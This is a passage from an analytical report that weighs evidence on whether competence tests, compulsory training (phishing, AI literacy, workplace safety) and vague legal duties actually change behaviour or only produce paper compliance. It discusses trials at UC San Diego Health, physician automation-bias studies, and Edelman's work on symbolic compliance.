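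Approval rates have since risen. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives an approval rate of 92% (370 of 403 gateway 2 decisions) for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. For repairs to existing buildings, the rate rose from 32% in November 2025 to 93%.

The approval rate leaves out applications that never reached a decision, so it does not show that the industry became competent in a year. In the 12 weeks to 1 May 2026, the regulator approved 71% of the 323 applications it decided, according to the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026). Another 298 applications were invalid or withdrawn by the applicants. If those count as failures, the approval rate drops to about 37%. The November figures for gateway 2 do not include the number of invalid or withdrawn applications.

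The regulator changed too, hiring its own engineers and inspectors, talking to applicants during the process, and more often approving designs on condition that developers settle minor details later. *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee* (The Construction Index, 2025) reports that a House of Lords committee had criticised the regulator's guidance on how to demonstrate safety as unclear. Some early applications may therefore have failed because of poor paperwork rather than poor design.

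Better evidence comes from the planning stage, where safety officials comment on fire safety in the layout of tall residential buildings. They objected to 57% of applications in 2022, 35% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. The regulator attributes the fall partly to designers considering fire earlier and partly to new guidance that tall blocks should have a second staircase. That guidance is close to a plain rule, and most of the early objections were to designs with a single staircase. Much of the apparent growth in expertise may therefore be people following a clearer instruction, which benefits residents just as much.

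### Pilots and laboratories: testing the work itself

Under the traditional European system, airline pilots have an operator's check every six months and a licence check every year throughout their careers, normally in a simulator. The examiner sets up emergencies such as an engine failure at take-off, and the pilot has to fly within numerical limits. With one engine out, for example, the pilot must stay within 10 degrees of the heading and between 5 knots below and 10 knots above the target speed. Failing one item fails the whole section. A pilot who fails one section retakes it, and a pilot who fails two retakes everything. If a pilot's rating expires before they pass, they may not fly that type of aircraft until they do.

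American medical laboratories have a comparable system, which Congress expanded in 1988 after newspapers reported that laboratories had missed cancers in cervical smears. For most of the common tests the law covers, an approved organisation sends the laboratory five samples three times a year without revealing the correct results. The laboratory has to get at least four right, or all five for blood groups, where a mistake can kill a transfusion patient. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as unsuccessful performance. The federal agency may at first order training or technical help. If the failures continue, it can stop the laboratory from doing that test until the laboratory passes two rounds in a row.

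A pass mark of four out of five is more lenient than it sounds. A laboratory that gets one sample in ten wrong, at random, will pass about 92% of rounds and has only about a 2% chance of failing at least two of a year's three rounds. For a laboratory that gets three samples in ten wrong, that chance is 46%. The scheme is better at detecting systematic faults, such as a badly calibrated machine, because these spoil all five samples at once.

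For cervical smears, the test applies to individuals. Each year, everyone who reads the slides has two hours to read ten of them and needs 90 points out of 100 to pass. Someone who gets nine slides right normally passes. But a reader who calls a slide normal when it shows cancer or a serious precancerous change loses five points on top of the usual ten, so one such mistake lowers the score to 85 and fails the reader. After a second failure, colleagues have to recheck the reader's slides. After a third, the reader must stop reading slides until they have taken at least 35 hours of further training and passed a longer test.

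### Do the tests make people better?

*Proficiency Testing Performance in US Laboratories* (Howerton et al., 2010) followed laboratories' results from 1994 to 2006 and found that failures became less common. This is encouraging but weak evidence that proficiency testing improves laboratories' work, because the study had no comparison group of laboratories without it, the machines improved over the same years, and laboratories may have stopped offering the tests they were bad at. Airline safety data also lack a comparison group, since every airline pilot takes the checks.

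A small randomised trial, *The Effect of Testing on Skills Learning* (Kromann, Jensen and Ringsted, 2009), isolates the effect better. Danish medical students took a resuscitation course in which one group spent the last half hour on a test and the other on more practice. Two weeks later, the tested group scored about 83% on a simulated cardiac arrest and the other about 73%. At a six-month follow-up, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically clear. So testing can improve skills as well as measure them, but the benefit probably fades, which is a reason to repeat the test.

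An old objection to testing competence is that people learn to pass the test. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) examined it in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. They tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure. When the emergencies came in the way the pilots knew from their regular training, they responded well and in similar ways. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, as they would on a real flight, the responses were worse and varied widely from pilot to pilot.

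Laboratories can prepare even more simply, by taking extra care with the test samples. For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent urine samples to 13 laboratories through drug treatment clinics, disguised as samples from patients. Some laboratories missed every sample that contained cocaine, and others missed none. The researchers concluded that laboratories were more careful with samples they knew to be tests. American law now requires laboratories to handle test samples exactly as they handle patients' samples, and a laboratory that deliberately sends test samples elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate. Inspectors can enforce the ban on sending samples away, but it is much harder to establish whether a technician gave a test sample extra care.

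A passing result can also hide earlier failures. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, after the captain responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. He had failed several flight checks and passed each on a later attempt. Congress then required airlines to review pilots' past results more closely. It also raised the flying experience required of co-pilots, normally to 1,500 hours, although both Colgan pilots had more than 2,000.

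The objection is weaker where the test closely resembles the job. A pilot who practises engine failures to pass a check on them also learns to handle them. Preparation does harm when the test is narrower or more predictable than the work, but examiners can broaden the test and vary it. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two groups of ten pilots on the same kinds of problem, one with predictable exercises and the other with varied, unannounced ones. The second group coped better in a later surprise scenario. European rules now let airlines replace the fixed cycle of checks with a programme of changing scenarios, in which examiners grade broader abilities such as decision-making and workload management. These abilities are closer to what passengers need from a pilot, but examiners have to judge them without a tolerance in knots or degrees.

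## Whether required training makes people more capable

In the Interserve case, the ICO counted poor staff training as a security failing. Researchers can test whether such training prevents mistakes. Phishing emails pose as messages from a trusted sender to get people to click a link or type in a password, and an employer can send harmless imitations and count who falls for them. Phishing is therefore one of the few subjects of compulsory training with good evidence about what people do at work, and there is much less evidence on AI training.

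### Completion records, quiz scores and behaviour

Evidence about training comes at three levels. A completion record shows that someone finished a course. A quiz score shows what they knew shortly afterwards. Behaviour on the job, measured without their knowledge, shows what they ordinarily do.

Passing a training test does not guarantee good performance at work. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky et al., 2025) describes a European holding company where new employees had to answer eight of ten security questions correctly before they could use internal systems, and had to repeat the course every year. At the same company, a fake notification from a project management tool fooled 36% of recipients.

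Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) found the same gap when they combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training. Knowledge and attitudes improved by 1.02 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary), which would put the average trained person ahead of about 85% of untrained people. Behaviour improved by only 0.36 standard deviations, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 0.80. The evidence on knowledge is solid, but the evidence on behaviour is weak and uncertain. Because the range includes both no effect and a large one, the paper's conclusion that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour is too strong.

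Researchers still rely on quizzes because they are quick. In *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), 36 American students spent 30 minutes on one of two training platforms, then they and 15 untrained students answered 25 multiple-choice questions. A study like this can show which platform teaches the material better, but not whether a student will hesitate over a fake parcel notice three months later.

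### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The most informative trial of phishing training took place at a large Californian healthcare organisation. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails that UC San Diego Health sent its staff in 2023. The data covered 19,789 employees and ten different emails. Each employee belonged to one of five groups of about 3,950 people, assigned at random for the whole trial. The groups differed in what people saw if they clicked:

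- an error page that did not mention phishing (the untrained group)
- a page of general tips
- a general question-and-answer exercise
- a page pointing out the warning signs in the email they had just clicked on
- a question-and-answer exercise about that email

The four lessons are forms of embedded training, which teaches people at the moment they make a mistake. Some people in every group received each email, so easier emails cannot explain a difference between the groups.

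| Subject of the fake email | Untrained group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| **Average of all ten emails** | **13.8%** | **12.0%** |

Training reduced the click rate on phishing emails by 1.7 percentage points. The trial was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain this, but the benefit is small compared with the differences in click rate between emails. If each person in a ten-person office received one of these emails, training would lower the probability of at least one click, which is often all an attacker needs, from about 77% to 72%.

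Employees also had to take an online security course every year that focused heavily on phishing and similar tricks. Because the course was compulsory, Ho and colleagues had no untrained group to study, so they compared people who had taken it at different times of the year. Earlier studies had found that the benefits of such courses fade within months. If the course worked, people who had just finished it should therefore have clicked less than people who had taken it long before. They did not, and even employees who were overdue for the course did no worse than the rest. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with untrained people, because a course whose benefit never faded would produce the same result.

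Embedded training probably had a small effect partly because few people paid attention to it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of all sessions. Some sessions may have been recorded as lasting zero seconds because browser settings blocked the timer. People completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons does not seem to explain the inattention.

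Embedded training also misses most of the people who need it. In a typical round, only about 10% of recipients clicked, so the other 90% received no training. But by the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked on any of the seven earlier emails.

### The 19% result

The trial's most encouraging result was that people who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who were given an exercise but never completed one. For someone with a 12% chance of clicking, that would mean a chance of about 10%.

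However, the comparison was not randomised, because people chose whether to finish the exercise the hospital assigned them. Those who finish a security exercise they could close are probably more careful in general and might have clicked less anyway, which researchers call a selection effect.

Ho and colleagues give a reason to think that the interactive exercise itself caused some of the reduction in clicks. If careful people were just more likely to finish lessons, those who finished the static pages should also have clicked less later, and they did not. But finishing an interactive exercise meant answering every question, whereas finishing a static page only meant scrolling to a button at the end. People completed 16% to 24% of the interactive sessions and 24% to 33% of the static ones, so the interactive exercise may have selected for more conscientious people. Ho and colleagues leave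 open whether the benefit would extend to everyone else.

Selection can also make training look harmful. Each additional static lesson a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. But only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons, and although the statistical model adjusted for earlier failures, it may not have fully removed this difference.

### Other trials at work

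An experiment before the trial in California had a more surprising result. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes how a company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw an optional training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half clicked more often than the other half, 3,593 times against 3,087, or on roughly 6.1% of emails against 5.2%.

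Lain and colleagues suspected that the training page gave people a false sense of security. Their later study at a Swiss company, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), provided some support for this. Some of the 25 employees they interviewed had mistaken the training page for a sign that the IT department had stopped a real attack.

The 2024 study also tried to find out which part of embedded training works. The company sent 4,554 employees three fake emails over about six weeks. Some employees who entered their login details saw a training page. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group never learned that they had failed. Among people who failed at least once early enough to show improvement, 7.9% of the control group entered their details all three times,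 compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who received the warning.

The warning worked about as well as the lesson, so Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the content, which employees rarely read. The 7.9% represents only about ten people, though, and the 0.7% represents one.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training at an American financial technology firm before sending employees a fake phishing email. One group watched videos and took a quiz, and another did the same and then practised on sample emails. Each person received one fake email within three months. About 10.5% of the trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained ones, and practice made no clear difference.

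This result is less conclusive than the title suggests. Only 462 of the 12,511 participants were untrained, because the firm's compliance rules required most staff to take the course on schedule. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, the margin of error runs from about two fewer clicks per 100 emails to about three and a half more, so the data are consistent with a benefit as large as the one in California. Training also seemed to help more with the hardest emails than with the easy ones, but if the emails were spread evenly, only about 170 untrained people received a hard one.

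The firm's data also show how misleading a small sample can be. An earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), covered about 4,000 employees, according to its abstract. It reported that interactive training raised the rate at which employees reported suspicious emails by 37%. In the full sample the rates were 9.9% and 8.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Why the studies disagree

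Many earlier experiments found clear benefits from training. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists several, including one from 2008 in which 311 people still did better a week after embedded training. Most of the studies it lists were small, and their sessions often lasted about ten minutes. Christian Dameff, who worked on the California trial, described the usual laboratory method to SC Media: "Pull in some grad students, test 'em, train 'em, test 'em again."

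Laboratory volunteers read the training material because they came to do so, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on it. The laboratory results may therefore be correct about what training can do when people pay attention, while the workplace trials show what happens when people have other work to finish.

Some positive workplace studies have a different problem, the lack of an untrained comparison group. Tóth and colleagues sent more than 13,000 fake emails to about 1,300 employees over a year. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short lesson before going back to work. Successful attacks halved within six months, and Tóth and colleagues think compulsory training may succeed where voluntary training failed. But the share of people who fell for an email ranged from 0% to 36%, depending on the email. Without an untrained group receiving the same emails, it is hard to tell how much of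 the decline came from training and how much from less convincing emails or a general rise in alertness. It is also uncertain whether making the training compulsory explains the decline. Training at the financial firm was compulsory too, and enforced training did not clearly help the employees who failed repeatedly in the 2024 Swiss study.

Company records can also make training look worse than it is. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,341 employees of an American university over 17 campaigns of fake emails. People who had clicked on one fake email, and so had seen the training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. This gap alone does not show that the page made people worse, because people saw it only after clicking, and some people click more than others whatever they have read. After adjusting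 for this, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click and its lesson together raised the chance of clicking on the next fake email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They could not fully separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click, because everyone who clicked saw a page.

Results also depend on which outcome researchers count. In the 2024 Swiss study, the training page had no clear effect on clicks but reduced the number of people who then entered their login details. The California trial counted only clicks, so it may have missed people who clicked, noticed something odd and closed the page.

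### Training people to catch AI mistakes

The AI literacy duty is based on the idea that people who understand how AI fails will make better decisions when they use it. To test this directly, researchers could give trained and untrained people the same AI advice, some of it wrong, and count how often each group accepts the wrong advice.

Wrong advice can mislead even experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience in radiology helped, but the experiment had no group trained to use AI.

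A randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 comes closer to testing whether training makes people more capable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

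The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 points. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases where its advice was correct, it scored about 62% on the others.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice. The training may still have helped. The trial had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done much worse. Some of the gap may also come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice, since the comparison group had a correct answer available for every case.

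A second randomised trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation. All 60 doctors had received AI training, so the trial cannot isolate what the training added. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that AI support may help more when doctors also receive AI literacy training. But comparing separate trials mixes the effect of training with differences in the doctors, the cases and the AI models.

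Courses often tell people to check the AI's sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that this advice can backfire. The study tested 46 doctors with and without AI help but did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones. AI help raised their overall accuracy from 71% to 83%. The doctors also judged whether the sources the AI cited supported its answer.

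| When the doctor and the AI disagreed | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: doctor switched to its answer | 34% | 77% |
| AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

Doctors were more willing to accept an answer, whether right or wrong, when they thought a source supported it. The doctors rated the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

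These figures also show why general suspicion is a poor goal for AI training. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree 100 times and one of them is right each time. If the AI is right 70 times, doctors who behave as in the right-hand column end up with about 64 correct answers, and those in the left-hand column with about 51. If the AI is right only 40 times, the right-hand group gets about 52 and the left-hand group about 69. Trusting the AI more gives better results once it is right in more than about 57 disagreements. Training that makes people warier in general will therefore help when the system is poor and do harm when it is good. The useful skill is telling good answers from bad ones, so a fair test has to measure both how often people reject wrong advice and how often they accept right advice.

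Educators are starting to design exercises to teach this skill. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then practised with a chatbot. It also notes that evidence on automation bias at this stage of training is limited.

### Safety training: behaviour and injuries

Workplace safety training has been studied for longer, and researchers have also examined whether safer behaviour leads to fewer injuries. In *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Training*, Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012) examined 22 randomised trials and found strong evidence that training improves how workers behave, but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries or illness. They recommended that employers keep training their workers without expecting large effects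 on health.

Training may prevent injuries even where the evidence is insufficient, because injuries are rare and a trial has to be very large to detect a change. In a hypothetical workforce where three in 100 workers are injured each year and training prevents a fifth of those injuries, a trial would need more than 11,000 workers in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A trial that counts how many workers wear a harness needs far fewer people.

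Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006) combined 95 mostly non-randomised studies in *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods*. They found that more engaging training, such as hands-on practice, was associated with greater gains in knowledge and larger reductions in accidents than lectures or pamphlets were.

Safety training seems to change behaviour more reliably than phishing training does. This is probably because workers know when they need to put on a harness and supervisors can see whether they do, whereas people who click on a phishing email usually don't realise they need to be careful. Overseeing an AI system is more like spotting a phishing email, because a wrong answer often looks just like a right one.

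### What the evidence favours

The evidence supports practice over passive reading, but less strongly than one might expect. The safety studies and the 19% result both favor practice, but practice on sample emails did not clearly help at the financial firm. Practice probably needs to resemble the situation in which people make the mistake, which would fit the finding that pilots who train with unannounced emergencies cope better with later surprises.

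The case for feedback is somewhat better. In the 2024 Swiss study, telling people that they had failed and warning them worked about as well as a lesson. Hydari and colleagues found that the wording of the page mattered too. Pages that told people to report suspicious emails, or that explained the emotions and mental shortcuts a phishing email exploits, largely removed the tendency to click again. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. Their findings come from one university's records, not a randomised comparison.

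Testing people on the real task shows managers how often they make mistakes, even if training doesn't work. Managers at UC San Diego Health learned from fake emails that almost a third of recipients would click on a message about vacation policy. An employer could similarly test how well a recruiter catches AI errors by mixing faulty rankings into the recruiter's normal work, as long as the employer also counts the correct rankings that the recruiter rejects.

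Sometimes the best response to a failed test is to change the system. In the 2021 trial, a short warning above suspicious emails cut clicks by 64%, from 3,964 to 1,427, a far larger drop than any lesson produced in these trials. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money may gain more than they would from training by using hardware login keys and password managers that don't fill in passwords on the wrong website. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* repeats this advice.

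These trials compared people who received a particular course with people who did not, so none of them tested a legal duty to train. An employer under such a duty may also hire a security specialist or set up a way to report suspicious emails, or it may do nothing new. To measure the duty's effect, researchers would have to compare organisations that have it with similar ones that don't.

Training rules can also make it harder to find out whether training works. Compliance rules kept the untrained group small at the financial firm, and UC San Diego Health had no untrained group because it required every employee to take the annual course. The financial firm satisfied the rules by training its untrained group after the study. Any large employer with a yearly requirement could still test its training by randomly assigning employees to take the course in January or December and comparing the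 two groups in between.

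## Paper compliance and real change under vague duties

Paper compliance occurs when an organisation produces documents and policies but what it can do stays the same. For example, training may leave completion records without changing what staff do. Some scholars blame vague legal duties for this, drawing mainly on the American sociologist Lauren Edelman. Her *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) followed personnel practices in 52 organisations after the civil rights laws of the 1960s.

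### How paperwork could replace substance

The argument has four steps:

1. A law is vague, so firms cannot know what it requires of them.
2. They adopt visible structures that look lawful, such as a written policy, a compliance officer or a complaints procedure, and they copy one another.
3. Regulators and courts start to treat these structures as proof of compliance.
4. Firms then have no legal reason to make the structures work, so the purpose of the law drops out.

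The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned workplace discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination or require employers to set up any particular procedure. Employers filled the gap with equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, call this process "legal endogeneity", because the law's content ends up coming from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

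Vagueness is only one of the conditions for paper compliance. *Organizations and Law* (2024), a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Edelman's work, identifies three from her 1992 article on civil rights law: the law is ambiguous, it regulates procedures, and it is weakly enforced. So the theory gives no reason to expect much paper compliance where an authority strongly enforces a vague duty.

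The history of American employers fits the first two steps. In the 52 organisations, Edelman found that the civil rights laws made arbitrary management look illegitimate, which encouraged the spread of formal procedures. Kelly and Dobbin, in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, add that it took both ambiguity and active federal enforcement to make employers hire specialists in the 1970s. When the Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, the specialists already in place kept the programmes going under a new name.

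None of this shows that the structures were empty, and some of them worked even in the field that produced the theory. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) summarises a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly. According to that summary, structures with concrete goals for which someone would hold the employer to account increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little.

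### What judges did with the structures

The step about courts has the best data. Krieger and colleagues used the 2011 study's sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, drawn by taking roughly every fiftieth case in a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge had treated 45 kinds of structure. They counted a judge as "deferring" if the judge treated a structure's existence as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously asking whether the structure worked.

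In a New York case from 2000, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor and did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged both flaws but still counted the policy in the employer's favour. A court did better in 1986 when it examined a power company's rule against employing relatives. It noticed that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and it ruled for a woman who had lost a promotion because of the rule.

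Deference became more common as the structures spread. In the trial courts it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s.

Deference was also associated with workers losing their cases. The table applies the study's published coefficients to a worker who would otherwise have a 43% chance of winning at least part of the case, the sample average.

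| What the judge did with one of the employer's structures | Worker's chance of winning something |
|---|---|
| Relied on it without examining it | 20% |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 19% |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 98% |

A policy that judges had not reviewed helped an employer almost as much as one they had approved after review. Judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

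The study can't establish that deference decided the cases. A judge may dismiss a claim because the worker's evidence is thin and still mention the company's policy. Krieger and colleagues found that neither judges' politics nor the habits of individual judges explained the link, but these checks don't measure the strength of the worker's evidence, which is the obvious rival explanation. They answer that the direction of cause hardly matters for the theory, since employers who read these opinions will conclude either way that a policy offers protection. That seems right about what employers learn, but it doesn't show that workers lost cases they should have won.

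According to Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, American legislators and courts in other fields, including pollution, securities and health care, reduce or remove an organisation's liability if it can show "effective" internal compliance structures, though there is little evidence that such structures prevent misconduct.

### Privacy: two sets of interviews

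Ari Waldman, an American law professor, thinks privacy law is going the same way. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed privacy professionals, engineers, lawyers and vendors of compliance software, surveyed people in the industry and sat in on its webinars. His later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on nearly four years of such fieldwork, including reviews of internal procedures.

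Waldman found that companies often responded to privacy law with symbols of compliance, which he lists in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) as privacy policies, impact assessments (written reviews of the risks of a planned use of data), trainings, audits and paper trails. Some professionals read the law as being about risk to the company rather than to its customers. In one trade journal, an article on the GDPR's "risk-based approach" spent most of its length on how assessments could protect the business. Employees who wanted more privacy had little effect on products. By Waldman's account, managers moved budgets away from them, put them in separate departments, or had them report to people who could ignore them.

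He met many of his interviewees at privacy industry conferences. For an earlier round, he had asked interviewees to suggest others, then recruited more widely at engineering conferences and through mailing lists to reduce the resulting bias. This is a sensible way to learn how paper compliance works inside firms, but it doesn't show how many firms practise it, how they compare with firms under clearer laws, or what the same products would have collected if the companies had employed no privacy staff.

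Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground*, their 2015 book on the United States, Germany, Spain, France and the United Kingdom. They found that companies' privacy practices were deepest in the US and Germany, where the duties were broad and left much to the company, regulators were active, and privacy officers had influence at the top of the firm. The main US regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, relied on an open-ended power to stop "unfair" and "deceptive" practices. Waldman reports that the American officers treated legal rules as a floor, and that several described themselves as stewards of other people's data. In Spain and France, where companies had to register much of their data processing with the authority, privacy officers' work more often consisted of legal formalities.

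Bamberger and Mulligan's method explains some of the difference. They asked regulators, lawyers, academics and others to name the leading privacy officers, then interviewed those officers, nine of them in the US. So their book describes good firms as their own privacy officers see them. The five countries they studied also differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered. German companies, for instance, have works councils with a say over the monitoring of staff.

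The two accounts can be true of the same company, because a privacy officer can sincerely describe a serious programme that never reaches the engineers. Many of the engineers Waldman talked to made privacy decisions case by case and put speed first, even where the privacy officer had thought hard about customers' trust.

### Does privacy law follow the four steps?

The claim that firms cannot know what privacy law requires has some merit. Waldman points out that the GDPR requires "unambiguous" consent for ordinary data and "explicit" consent for sensitive data, and that no official document makes the difference clear. The Federal Trade Commission requires "adequate" notice but has never defined it, and it brings only about ten privacy cases a year from which anyone could infer the meaning. But other scholars he cites think lawyers can work out what the law requires from guidance and past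 cases, and the Capita case supports this view, at least for large companies.

Few people dispute that firms then adopt visible structures, but they disagree about what the structures are worth. The privacy lawyer Al Gidari told Axios that it was a "false conclusion" to say that assessments do not work. Daniel Solove, a law professor whose company TeachPrivacy sells privacy training, thinks privacy programmes are generally good, though he grants that Waldman's criticisms need an answer. Solove has a commercial interest, but Waldman's evidence doesn't refute him, because a programme can be full of paperwork and still stop a few bad products.

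The prediction that authorities will accept the structures is the least accurate, at least for security in Europe. The EU's highest court told judges to look at what measures achieve in practice, and the British regulator fined Capita despite its security accreditation. The prediction is more accurate for duties whose results are harder to observe. The decisions on data protection officers mostly concerned formal matters such as appointments and reporting lines, and the European Commission told firms that an internal record of AI training was enough. Similarly, Edelman and colleagues found that American judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on things they could not observe, such as an employer's motives.

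If authorities check more than firms' documents, firms still have a legal reason to care whether their compliance structures work. That reason is stronger the more often authorities check, and for most firms covered by the GDPR the chance of a fine in any year is tiny.

### Pollution plans and safety inspections

Interviews and court opinions do not measure whether anyone ended up better protected. Environmental and workplace safety researchers have been able to count results.

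Around 1990, fourteen American states began to require factories that used toxic chemicals to plan how to use or release less of them. A factory had to study its processes, identify ways to cut pollution and write a plan. The laws mostly left the targets to the factory and did not oblige it to carry the plan out, so a factory could easily comply on paper without cutting its pollution.

The environmental economist Lori Bennear tested these planning laws in a 2007 study of about 31,000 factories, comparing changes in states with and without them. Factories under a planning law cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% relative to the others and were more likely to report process changes that prevented pollution at the source. The effect lasted for up to six years after a state adopted its law and then faded, perhaps because factories had by then made the cheap improvements they identified through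 planning.

States chose whether to pass these laws, so the ones that did may have been pushing factories in other ways too. The factories also reported their own releases. Bennear later showed, using Massachusetts data, that some of the apparent decline in such figures can come from factories dropping below the reporting threshold. The true effect may well be smaller than 30%. Even so, if the fourth step always held, a pure paperwork duty should have had no effect.

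California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in high-risk industries at random for inspection, which makes the evidence on inspections stronger. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or made firms less likely to survive.

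The trial measures the effect of inspections, which enforce precise rules as well as general ones, so it is weak evidence about vagueness itself. A better comparison is California's vaguer requirement that employers have an effective programme for preventing injuries. In 2012 the research organisation RAND evaluated how the agency enforced this requirement. Inspectors often checked only whether a written programme existed, and injuries did not clearly fall after they penalised employers for lacking one. When inspectors went further and penalised an employer for failing to train workers, fix hazards or investigate accidents, injuries fell by more than 20% over the next two years. These inspections were not random, and a workplace inspected after a bad year will often improve anyway. But the same should have been true of workplaces penalised for lacking a written programme, and their injuries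 did not clearly fall.

### Exact rules get ticked too

If vagueness were the main cause of paper compliance, precise rules should cure it. They often don't.

In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring its hospitals to publish how often surgical teams completed a safety checklist, with steps such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The hospitals reported completing it in well over 90% of operations. In a 2014 study, David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 100,000 operations before the checklist with about as many after it, at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that chance could explain, and complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Earlier trials elsewhere had found large benefits from similar checklists, so the list itself was probably not the problem, and a team can tick "discussed expected blood loss" without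 having discussed it much.

Paper compliance also occurs in privacy law. The GDPR specifies what a company's record of its data processing must contain, and Waldman observes that clear privacy rules tend to be about process, so software can generate the paper trail. A company can meet the record-keeping requirement without collecting any less data.

### When the structures do something

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on civil rights law, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. The studies above suggest some answers, but no one has tested those answers against each other.

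The people who run a compliance structure need enough authority to overrule others. Kalev and colleagues found that making particular people responsible for results did more for diversity than training managers did. The privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan admired had access to the board, whereas the employees in Waldman's account reported to people who could ignore them. Many data protection officers also lack time and training. Most organisations will say that their officer is independent, but an inspector could test this by asking for the last three projects that the officer delayed or changed, and what happened next.

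Publication helps if the published figure measures what the law is meant to change. Factories under the planning laws also had to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, in a national register that neighbours and journalists could read. Ontario published completion rates, which gave hospitals a reason to complete checklists. Similarly, publishing the share of staff who have taken an AI course gives an employer a reason to increase attendance, but not necessarily competence.

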